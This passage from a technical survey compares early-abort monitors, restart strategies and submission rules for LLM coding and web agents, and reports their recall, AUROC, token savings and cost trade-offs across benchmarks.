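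| Environment and model | 90% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 57% | 45% | 32% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 43% | 27% | 15% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 36% | 32% | 21% | 11% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 52% | 42% | 26% |

Savings depend heavily on how the recall target is divided among the gates. At 95% recall, the best single gate saved between 1% and 26%, while six gates with equal minimums saved nothing. The six gates failed partly because there was too little data. The researchers set the thresholds on about 160 runs, but it takes at least 149 successes, with none stopped, to be 95% confident that a gate lets 98% of successes continue. In practice, a gate with a minimum of 98% or more stopped nothing, while six gates at 95% or less could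 together lose too many successes. The search could turn some gates off and use the others where the probes worked best. For Llama on WebShop, that was after the second round, because its earlier probes were close to chance.

The search does not guarantee the recall of the whole run. To get a guarantee, the user has to freeze the chosen combination and test it once on new runs. This test gives a valid lower bound on recall however many combinations the search tried, but only for runs of the same kind. If the monitor stops none of $n$ successful test runs, the lower bound on its recall is $0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. Showing a recall of at least 95% therefore takes at least 59 successful runs, and showing 99% takes at least 299.

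The savings in the table are for the two-point margin, not this test. Average recall was within 2.4 points of the target in every case, but individual repetitions varied more. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, up to 4 of 20 repetitions missed the target, compared with up to 12 without the margin.

### A small model that watches from outside

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents that needs only the text of the run. It consists of five trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy receives an excerpt with the number of steps so far and the three most recent actions and their results. For training, the researchers labelled every excerpt from a failed run "abort", and excerpts from successful runs "continue" or, near the end, "deliver". The failure score is the average probability that the five copies assign to "abort". The monitor doesn't generate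 text, so a check costs about $0.00024. When the researchers prompted large models to judge the same excerpts, each check cost 8 to 326 times as much.

The monitor checks a run every three steps, starting at step 5. Liang and colleagues set its threshold using the highest score from each successful run in a sample, with a target false-abort rate of 5%. They then tested the monitor on recorded runs.

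Their main measure is the cost per retained solve, which is all spending on the agent and the monitor divided by the number of successes that survive. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's costs that aborting avoids, $m$ the monitor's cost as a share of the agent's original costs, and $r$ the false-abort rate. The monitor changes the cost per retained solve by a factor of

$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r},$$

so it lowers the cost only if $g > m + r$. Claude Opus 5 was the best judge in the study at ranking runs, with an AUROC of 0.75 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts at SWE-bench Verified. It avoided 16% of the agent's costs, but its own checks cost 45%, so the cost per retained solve rose by 35%.

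| Benchmark and agent's model | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Total spending | Cost per retained solve | Same, with the cheapest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −5% | −4.5% | +8.4% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% | +0.2% | +10.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −45% | −24.2% | 0.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −36% | −30.6% | −29.0% |

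The same threshold that stopped 1% of Luna's successful runs on Verified stopped 28% on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs gave the monitor more chances to make a mistake, and that the scores of successful runs may also have shifted. The shift in scores is probably the main cause. A typical successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, so the monitor checked it three times on Verified and four times on Pro. If errors were independent, a rule that stops 1% of runs in three checks would stop only about 1.3% in four.

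A lower cost per retained solve doesn't always make the monitor worthwhile. The published figures for Luna on Pro imply that the monitor saved about $11 but lost 40 solves, a saving of roughly 27 cents per lost solve. An unmonitored solve cost about 16 cents, so a user with an endless queue of similar tasks could spend the savings on other tasks and gain more solves than the monitor lost. A user with a fixed list of tasks, for whom a repair is worth $20 as in the earlier example, would lose far more than the monitor saved. With Sonnet on Pro, where runs are more expensive, the monitor saved roughly $15 to $20 per lost solve.

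Aborting can also keep wrong patches from reaching the user. If every failed run would have submitted a wrong patch, stopping 21 failures and 9 successes is worthwhile even without savings, as long as a wrong patch does at least 0.43 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For Luna on Pro, the harm would have to be at least 1.33 times the good. When stopping a success and missing a failure are both very harmful, an expensive judge can be the better choice. On Sonnet's Pro runs, Opus 5 stopped 33 failures and only 5 successes.

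### Restarting with the saved edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a smaller monitor, FailFast, with a way to reuse work from the runs it stops. FailFast has 0.6 billion parameters and receives the issue, the last eight steps and the latest step that changed the patch. The researchers trained it on 11 runs by Qwen3.6-27B on each of 350 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also replayed the agent's commands and recorded how many of the hidden FAIL_TO_PASS tests the unfinished patch passed at each step. They used these records to train the monitor to estimate progress, but it does not need the hidden tests when it is in use.

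From step 20 onwards, FailFast votes at each step on whether the run will fail. It aborts the run after a set number of votes to stop, either in total or in a row. The user sets a false-positive budget, which is the highest acceptable false-abort rate. Wang and colleagues choose the voting rule that catches the most failures within that budget. The next table compares the results for a 5% budget with those of a rule that only counts steps.

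| Agent's model | Failures stopped | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by counting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The monitor trained on one model's runs also worked on the other three, although counting steps alone would have saved more than half as much in each case. The researchers chose the voting rules using the same runs they report, so the 5% rate is not a forecast for new runs. A check that used separate runs for choosing and testing the rules gave nearly the same results, but all the runs came from one benchmark, and StopLoss's threshold failed when the benchmark changed.

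After an abort, RestartSmart starts a new run with the same model and none of the old conversation. The agent gets a command that shows, applies or removes the edits from the stopped run. The edits are not applied at first, and the prompt warns that they may be wrong. To avoid saving a half-finished change, the system lets the old run continue until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without another.

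With Qwen3.6-27B and a 25% budget, this raised the share of resolved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%. A cold restart, which discards the edits, reached 66.8%. The published percentages correspond to 194 stopped runs out of 500.

| What happens to the 194 runs | Solved, of 114 that would have failed | Solved, of 80 that would have succeeded | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| They continue | 0 | 80 | 80 |
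| Cold restart | 23 | 58 | 81 |
| Restart with saved edits | 33 | 73 | 106 |

The cold restarts solved almost exactly as many tasks as the stopped runs would have, so on average those runs were no worse than fresh attempts at the same tasks. This fits *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) and *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which both found that such scores mostly track task difficulty. Using the saved edits solved 25 more tasks than cold restarts did. The agent would have solved 15 of those if the monitor had not stopped it, so the edits helped mainly by undoing the monitor's mistakes.

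At the same budget, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to 52.0% with saved edits and to 49.8% with a cold restart. Gemma4-31B rose from 62.2% to 65.2% with saved edits and to 63.6% with a cold restart. The difference between the two kinds of restart was statistically significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models combined, but not for either Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma4-31B. The tests treat all 500 runs per model as independent, although they are five attempts at each of 100 tasks, so they probably overstate the certainty.

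For Qwen3.6-27B, restarting with edits used 43.8% more tokens than a single run, and a cold restart used 18.2% more. Restarting with edits gained 5.2 percentage points, so the extra tokens are worthwhile if a repair is worth more than about 8.4 ordinary runs. Wang and colleagues did not compare the system with best-of-n, so it is unclear whether using the same tokens for complete second attempts would have achieved more.

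### What the monitors cost and what they rely on

The three designs report their savings in different units. The next table compares them at a nominal false-abort rate of 5%.

| | Activation probes | StopLoss | FailFast without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes lost | About 5% on average | 0–28% | About 5% |
| Saving | 14–45% of generated tokens | Up to 45% of spending | 15–20% of tokens |
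| Cost of running the monitor | Not measured | Already subtracted | 0.1–0.6% of the agent's computation, not subtracted |
| Who can run it | Whoever controls the agent's model | Anyone who can see the run's text | Anyone who can see the run's text |
| Tested on | A game and a shop | Two coding benchmarks | One coding benchmark |

None of these savings includes the cost of building the monitor. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a monitor pays for itself after

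$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{s\,\bar{C} - C_{\text{mon}}}$$

runs, where $C_{\text{data}}$ is the cost of collecting the data and training the monitor, $\bar{C}$ the average cost of a run, $s$ the share saved and $C_{\text{mon}}$ the monitor's cost per run. If the 800 labelled runs in one of their experiments were the only expense, the monitor would need about 1,800 further runs to recover it at a saving of 45%, and 5,900 at a saving of 14%. FailFast's 3,850 training runs would take about 19,000 runs to recover at 20.4%, although several models can share the monitor.

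Reinforcement learning avoids much of this work because it already produces many labelled runs of each task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) used such runs to stop others early, which cut training computation by up to 47.3%.

All three monitors work without the agent's own assessment, unlike the rule that aborts when the agent calls a task impossible. Of the three, the probes depend most on the agent, because they use its internal activations. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, at a recall target of 95%, the probes saved 41.6% of tokens. A classifier that used only token probabilities, lengths and error messages saved 9.9%, and adding those inputs to the probes did not help. The activations therefore contain signs of failure that the simpler inputs do not.

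StopLoss and FailFast work without access to the agent's model, but the text they receive includes the agent's explanations and the results of its self-tests. In a StopLoss excerpt from one SymPy task, local tests passed and the agent was ready to finish. The failure score never rose above 0.55, well below the 0.876 threshold for stopping, but the patch failed the hidden tests. In a scikit-learn task, the agent struggled repeatedly with its terminal and the run scored 0.955. StopLoss would have stopped that run, even though the agent's patch was correct.

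## Comparisons of repeated attempts at the same task

A monitor that predicts failure may be detecting hard tasks, bad attempts or both. The within-task AUROC separates these by comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. It therefore requires data in which agents attempted each task many times.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four public collections of repeated runs.

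| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Agent's model | Task–model combinations with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B | 41% and 35% |

LiveClawBench covers ten domains, and the other three contain coding tasks.

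### Scores that mostly reflect the task

In these collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate a pooled AUROC consist of runs from different task–model combinations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a difficulty oracle that, like the predictor in the earlier Django example, scores each run by how often the same model fails the same task. On the SWE-agent runs, the oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

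A trained monitor can detect a task's difficulty without the record of earlier attempts that the oracle needs. EarlyEval, a published monitor, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the SWE-rebench runs before the agent had done anything. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52.

Run length is a common warning sign with the same weakness. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 coding agents and found that harder tasks produce longer runs, which makes length look like a sign of failure. But on the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed. That comparison still mixes agents of different ability. With both task and model fixed, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that length had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 during the first ten turns, which is no better than chance. An unusually long run could still be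 a sign of failure after that point.

They also trained probes on the activations of two models and found an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 for each. With the Laguna runs, the test was sensitive enough to detect an AUROC of about 0.55. The activation probes described in the previous section predicted failure early in a text game and a simulated shop, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such probes may be detecting task difficulty. If so, the probes would still save tokens, but the savings would come from giving up on hard tasks.

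The same thing happens in mathematics. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used 128 problems with 256 recorded solutions each and trained a probe on the model's activations after the first four tokens of a solution. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

### When a failing run starts to look different

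Signs of a bad attempt appear later in some runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on features of the SWE-agent runs, such as error messages, repeated actions and the variety of tools used.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The later rows exclude short runs, which could distort the trend. But among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task figure also rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

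On the Qwen3-Coder runs, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for all twenty turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues think model strength explains much of this difference. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The figures for single models are unreliable because LiveClawBench has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. But the Llama models show the same trend. After ten turns, within-task AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest and 0.57 for the largest. Current agents are much stronger than Llama 3, so the near-chance results probably apply better to them.

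Srinivasan and colleagues examined 147,002 runs in four settings, each pairing a model with an agent program. Their data include the same 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs, and the two studies share an author, so agreement between the studies on those runs is not independent evidence. The other 79,928 runs are new. After 20,000 tokens, within-task AUROC was about 0.50 in all four settings, even though the agents had already made some progress. By then, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs still in progress had run a test and 33% had edited code.

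Srinivasan and colleagues then adapted the small FailFast monitor and trained it on pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, so that learning which tasks were hard could not help it. Its within-task AUROC over 32,406 attempts was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.51). It did no better on easy tasks, where a failure might have come from an avoidable early mistake.

On the Qwen3-Coder runs, a simpler predictor reached a within-task AUROC of 0.52 after 30,000 tokens, 0.54 after 40,000 and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. Even finished runs were hard to tell apart. Srinivasan and colleagues measured the share of the code changed by the reference repair that the agent had also edited. Although this measure requires knowing the correct answer, its within-task AUROC was only 0.62, because an agent can edit the right lines incorrectly.

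Some published results look better because researchers test the monitor at a set fraction of each run, such as a quarter of the way through. The length of the partial run then reveals the final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for one published monitor at the 25% point, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

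### Stopping a run to fund another task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how useful these signals are by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy chooses a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, and the tokens that run used are deducted from the budget. Solved tasks leave the pool, and the policy's score is the number of tasks it solves before the budget runs out.

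One policy used only knowledge of the tasks. It kept a probability distribution for each task's success rate, starting from another model's results and updating after every run. It used Thompson sampling, drawing a value from each distribution and choosing the task with the highest value per token. With 2 million tokens and the Qwen3.6 runs, it solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn and 173 for a policy that knew every success rate. These results somewhat overstate the policy's performance, because it also knew each task's average token use from the complete records.

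On 250 held-out tasks with the Laguna runs, a policy that took tasks in turn and used a monitor to stop runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget. It did no better than the same policy without the monitor. Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks when the monitor was added, but none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

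Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated monitors of different quality to see how good one would have to be to help. Adding a monitor to Thompson sampling began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors they tested mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. A likely reason is that a good policy on a tight budget uses its tokens on easy tasks, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

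The range of 0.84 to 0.93 is specific to this replay, in which the decision comes after five turns and wrong patches do no harm. If wrong patches do harm, stopping a failing run also avoids that harm. But the agent can avoid it just as well by finishing the run and withholding the patch, and by then it has more evidence.

### Continuing or starting again

An agent can also abandon a run in order to try the same task again. Suppose that a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and costs one unit, and that the agent recognises a success and keeps trying until it gets one. Starting over costs $1/p$ on average. If the current run has used a share $u$ of its cost and now has a probability $q$ of succeeding, continuing costs $(1-u) + (1-q)/p$ on average. Restarting is therefore cheaper only when

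$$q < p(1-u).$$

If fresh attempts succeed 40% of the time and the current run is a quarter finished, the agent should restart only if the current run's chance of success has fallen below 30%. A monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.50 cannot identify such runs.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts by replaying recorded runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. After 20,000 tokens, a learned rule stopped the half of the runs with the lowest predicted chance of success. They replaced each stopped run with another recorded attempt at the same task, which had to finish within the remaining 55,000 tokens. For comparison, they also stopped the same share of runs at random.

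| Setting | Solved if all runs continue | Learned restarts | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The learned rule beat random restarts by up to 2 percentage points, although its scores could not rank attempts at the same task. To see how this can happen, suppose restarting lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% on an easy task and from 10% to 5% on a hard one. If each task has the same number of runs, restarting half of all runs at random lowers the overall success rate by 6.25 points, while restarting only the hard task's runs lowers it by 2.5 points. The second approach does better even though it doesn't distinguish between attempts at the same task, but both do worse than letting every run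 continue.

Srinivasan and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let $v_i$ be the change in expected success from restarting attempt $i$, and let $D_i$ be the learned rule's probability of stopping it minus the random rule's. With $N$ attempts in total, $n_t$ of them still running on task $t$, and bars for averages over those $n_t$ attempts, the difference between the two success rates is

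$$\sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\bar D_t \bar v_t \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \sum_{i \in t} (D_i - \bar D_t)(v_i - \bar v_t).$$

The left-hand sum measures the effect of choosing which tasks to interrupt, and the right-hand sum measures the effect of choosing among attempts at one task. For SWE-agent, the choice of tasks contributed 1.75 points and the choice of attempts 0.24. Over all four settings, the choice of attempts contributed between −0.11 and 0.24 points. The choice of tasks determined whether the learned rule beat the random one. The learned rule lost in two settings because it tended to interrupt tasks where a restart did more damage.

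Continuing also used fewer tokens. With SWE-agent, it averaged 68,100 tokens per task, while the learned restarts averaged 69,900 and solved fewer tasks. A restarted agent has to explore the repository again with fewer tokens left. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the two in 224 configurations across the four settings, varying the token limit, the stopping threshold and the rule. Continuing was better in 216, meaning that it did at least as well on both success rate and token use and better on at least one. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per task.

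The 224 configurations reuse the same runs, so they are not independent tests. Half of them had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left most replacements too few tokens to finish. In the more informative half, with limits of 75,000 or 100,000 tokens, continuing did better in 111 of 112 configurations.

Bulut found a similar pattern with one small model, Ministral-3 3B, on mathematics problems. With the same total token budget, continuing a partial solution beat restarting in all nine exact comparisons. These were cases where continuing from a late point already succeeded at least three times in four, which favours continuing. With a larger budget, restarts usually reached the same success rate, so continuing mostly saved tokens and rarely solved problems that restarting could not.

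### Evidence that attempts can be told apart

Some methods separate good attempts from bad ones, usually with information that an ordinary monitor lacks. Gill and colleagues convert each action and its result into vectors and train a small network to combine them into one vector per run. For a new task, they compute one average vector for some known successes and another for some known failures, then classify any other run by which average is closer. On complete runs, with about 33 labelled attempts at each task, the within-task AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the model.

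The method also works on some unfinished runs if it is allowed to abstain. With a 90% confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs and predicted 84% of those outcomes correctly, which saved 20% of all steps. On a medical diagnosis benchmark it did little better than chance. None of the benchmarks involves repairing software. The method also needs a labelled success for the same task. This is easy to get during training, where an agent attempts each task many times, but a user who already has a verified solution doesn't need another run.

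Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, compare unfinished attempts with one another. A judge model reads several attempts at one SWE-bench Verified task, writes criteria that distinguish them and scores each attempt. With eight attempts per task by Nemotron 3 Ultra and up to 60 steps visible to the judge, choosing the top-scoring attempt solved 67.6% of tasks. A random choice solved 58.6%, and a perfect choice would have solved 76.2%. The system also used the scores to decide which attempts to extend, so better ranking may not explain the whole gain over random choice.

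In a separate training experiment, Yao and colleagues gave the judge a set of criteria derived from labelled attempts at each task. Its ranking after 40 steps agreed with the tests on 61% of 21,938 pairs, roughly equivalent to a within-task AUROC of 0.61. This is clearly better than chance but well below 0.84.

The original FailFast monitor was also trained on more information than the version that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues used same-task pairs matched for progress and the hidden-test results of unfinished patches. Their monitor also raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, so the null result at 20,000 tokens does not show that it fails. Still, cold restarts after its alarms raised success rates by at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 to 5.2 points for restarts that kept the earlier edits. With Qwen3.6-27B, saving the edits for handover immediately after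 an alarm lost 18.8% of the interrupted runs that would have succeeded, while waiting for the edits to settle lost 8.8%.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a controller that chooses between extending partial work, starting over and stopping. On ProgramBench, which asks agents to reconstruct whole programs, it scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5, compared with 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex agent. With Opus 4.8, it led Claude Code by only 1.7 points. The controller also manages memory and divides the work among several agents, so these scores do not isolate the effect of its decisions to restart.

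### Measuring where a run was lost

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the exact state of the repository after a given step of a failed run, let the agent continue from there many times, and scored each continuation with the task's hidden tests. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the prefix value, which is the chance of success from that step with the remaining budget. The restart point is the earliest step at which a fresh run limited to the same remaining budget is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than a continuation.

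They applied this to 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. In 35 of them, the largest drop in prefix value came at or before the agent's first edit. The drop usually happened when the agent was reading code and adopted a wrong diagnosis. In 30 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss.

Four language models also read the failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. For 66% of their labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. The two newest models marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. So an attempt can go wrong early without a reader of the transcript being able to tell, which may be why early monitors do so poorly.

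The next table shows the estimated effect of restarting on the affected tasks, where a typical run succeeds 44% of the time.

| Where the agent restarts | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 57% |
| At the step with the largest drop | 56% |
| Once the chance of success is almost certainly below 15% | 53% |
| At a judge's label | 36–41% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% |

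The comparison favours the measured points because Shen and colleagues had measurements only for failed runs, so they assumed that a policy using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. They made no such assumption for the judges' labels, and false alarms on successful runs account for part of the labels' losses.

A further experiment avoids this problem by looking only at failed runs. Shen and colleagues launched 240 fresh runs, each with the budget that remained at one of 30 restart points. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% apparently comes from the same measurements used to select the restart points. Such selection favours points whose estimates are too low by chance, so the real advantage is probably smaller than 13 percentage points. With a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the estimated gain at the restart point was 5 percentage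 points, and restarting at the judges' labels again lowered the success rate.

No agent could use this method to decide when to stop. Measuring each run took about 331 continuations, plus eight ordinary runs to estimate the value of starting again. The method also needed a replayable environment and the hidden tests, and an agent with those tests could submit the first continuation that passed. The measurements are more useful for training and testing monitors, because they show where an attempt lost its chance of success.

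### What each signal can justify

Knowing how difficult a task is can justify skipping it or giving it more of the budget. This knowledge also transfers well between agents. In the replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the two models' success rates on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so results from one model can guide how much of the budget another gets for each task. Without earlier results, difficulty is much harder to predict. Srinivasan and colleagues obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.57 from simple features of the issue text and 0.61 after adding features from the first 20,000 tokens of the run. Starting a task therefore reveals a little about its difficulty, but usually not enough to justify a partial run for that purpose alone.

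Aborting a run to try the same task again requires evidence that the current attempt is sufficiently worse than a fresh one, and early monitors have not been shown to provide that evidence for strong coding agents. If the edits are kept, a mistaken abort loses less work, so weaker evidence can justify aborting.

A much weaker within-task signal is enough to be useful for choosing between two finished candidates, because the agent has already spent the compute to produce both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a within-task AUROC of 0.656 from behaviour alone on the complete runs of the Latent Programming Horizons collection. By the two-candidate formula given earlier, an agent that solves a task 50% of the time would succeed about 58% of the time if it used such a score to choose between two candidates.

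## Replays of when coding agents should submit

A coding agent usually produces several versions of its patch during a run, and it could submit any of them. Submitting early saves the remaining steps but gives up any repairs the agent would have made in them. Two studies from November 2026 measured both effects by testing the unfinished patches from recorded runs.

### Replaying and pricing a run

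Yang and colleagues restore the repository to its original state, rerun all the agent's recorded commands in order without calling the model, and save the patch after each one. They then run the hidden tests on every distinct patch, which shows when the patch became correct and whether a later edit broke it. Cim and colleagues get the same information by saving the patch after every step while the agent works.

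Yang and colleagues also price each step. The model receives the whole conversation again with every request, but text that the provider has already processed and cached is cheaper. Measured in units of one uncached input token, a request costs

$$U + 0.1H + 4O,$$

where $U$ is the number of uncached input tokens, $H$ the number of cached ones and $O$ the number of output tokens. A request with 1,000 uncached tokens, 19,000 cached tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs 1,000 + 1,900 + 2,000 = 4,900 units. The sum over all requests up to a given step is the cost of a run that stops there.

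Researchers can test any rule that only ends a run or chooses one of its patches on recorded runs alone. Until the rule acts, the agent receives the same inputs as it would without it, so the recorded steps are a fair sample of what the agent would do with the rule. A new prompt, a question to the agent or further training changes what the agent does next, so testing those takes new runs.

The method also assumes that the record or replay reproduces every intermediate state. The final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but this doesn't verify the states in between.

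Replays need far fewer tasks than separate runs because the rule and the ordinary agent are compared on the same run, so most differences due to luck cancel out. Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change in the share of solved tasks takes 56 tasks with replays and 1,184 with separate runs, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

### Work after the first correct patch

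Cim and colleagues tested five models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. They define termination lag as the number of steps between the first correct patch and the end of the run. In the next table, the first and last columns cover runs that reached a correct patch at some point, and the middle column covers runs that ended with one.

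| Model and benchmark | First edit already correct | Steps after the first correct patch (median share) | Correct patch broken for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 36% | 4% |

For Seed-OSS on the harder SWE-bench Pro, the first edit was already correct in 38% of such runs, and later edits permanently broke a correct patch in 4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9 and then worked for another 10 steps.

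The first column covers only runs that reached a correct patch at some point, so its high figures do not mean that an agent should submit its first edit. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Verified tasks, but the published percentages imply that its first edit was correct in about 36% of all runs. Submitting that edit every time would have lowered its success rate by about 8 percentage points. On Multilingual, Laguna's success rate would have fallen from 48% to about 25%.

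An agent that always stopped at its first correct patch would keep every success and also succeed in the runs where it otherwise broke a correct patch and failed. For Laguna on Multilingual, this would raise the success rate from 48% to about 52%. In another 31% of the Laguna runs that reached a correct patch, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, so a rule that stopped at the wrong moment could have submitted the broken version.

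Agents spent 48–63% of the extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15–29% on exploring the repository. In hindsight these steps were unnecessary, but the agent could not see the hidden tests and needed other evidence that it had succeeded. The termination lag is therefore an upper limit on what stopping after success could save, because in practice a stopping rule can use only the evidence available to the agent.

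### Submitting after a passing self-test

The most obvious evidence is a passing self-test. Yang and colleagues studied about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, using two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. SWE-agent adds its own file viewer and editor and asks for a review before submission. They counted a command as a self-test if it ran the repository's tests or a standard Python test tool after the agent had changed the code.

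With mini-SWE-agent, the main model studied, Qwen3.6-27B, got a passing self-test in 60% of runs. In those runs, it issued 18 more commands on average after the pass, which accounted for 42% of the cost. In 80–87% of them, it submitted the patch it already had when the test passed. With SWE-agent, the same model got a passing self-test in 90% of runs, and 66% of the cost of those runs came after the pass.

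They tested two main stopping rules:

- **First pass:** submit as soon as a self-test passes.
- **Twice passed:** submit when a self-test passes again and the patch has not changed since the previous pass.

The rules were designed on 712 runs and then tested on new tasks. With mini-SWE-agent, the first-pass rule saved 24–31% of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. The twice-passed rule saved 23% on 115 new tasks from Django and SymPy, with a loss of 1.7 points, and 18% on 78 tasks from seven other projects, with a loss of 1.3 points.

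Yang and colleagues then repeated the test on 386 new runs of the same 193 tasks, using criteria they had written down in advance. The twice-passed rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lost 1.0 point. Their standard for quality, called non-inferiority, required the 95% confidence interval to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The interval included larger losses, so the rule reliably saves money but may lose more successes than they were willing to accept.

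An earlier analysis of the same runs had found no loss and passed the test, but its scoring missed changes that the agent had staged (marked for saving in the Git version-control system). Some correct final patches therefore looked empty, which made running to the end appear worse than it was. The correction also cut the gain from a third rule from 1.3 points to 0.3. That rule lets the run finish and then goes back to the last patch that passed a self-test.

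Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the value of a repair. If a run costs 1 dollar and a correct repair is worth 20 dollars, as in the earlier example, the twice-passed rule saves about 23 cents per run and loses about 20 cents' worth of repairs, so it roughly breaks even. If wrong patches also do harm, the rule loses money, because each lost repair becomes a wrong submission.

### What a better rule could save

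Yang and colleagues measured the room for improvement by calculating hindsight bounds, the savings of an imaginary rule that can see the hidden-test results. One such rule can stop only at a passing self-test or at the end of the run. It chooses the earliest of these points with a correct patch, or the cheapest one if no patch is correct.

This imaginary rule would save 25% of the cost for Qwen3.6 with mini-SWE-agent and 57% with SWE-agent. For three models with mini-SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule achieved 68–77% of the possible saving, but it lost some successes that the imaginary rule would have kept. For models that rarely got a passing self-test, the imaginary rule would save at most 5%. One of these models, Qwen3-Coder, issued only 34 recognizable test commands in 230 runs and mostly checked its work with its own scripts.

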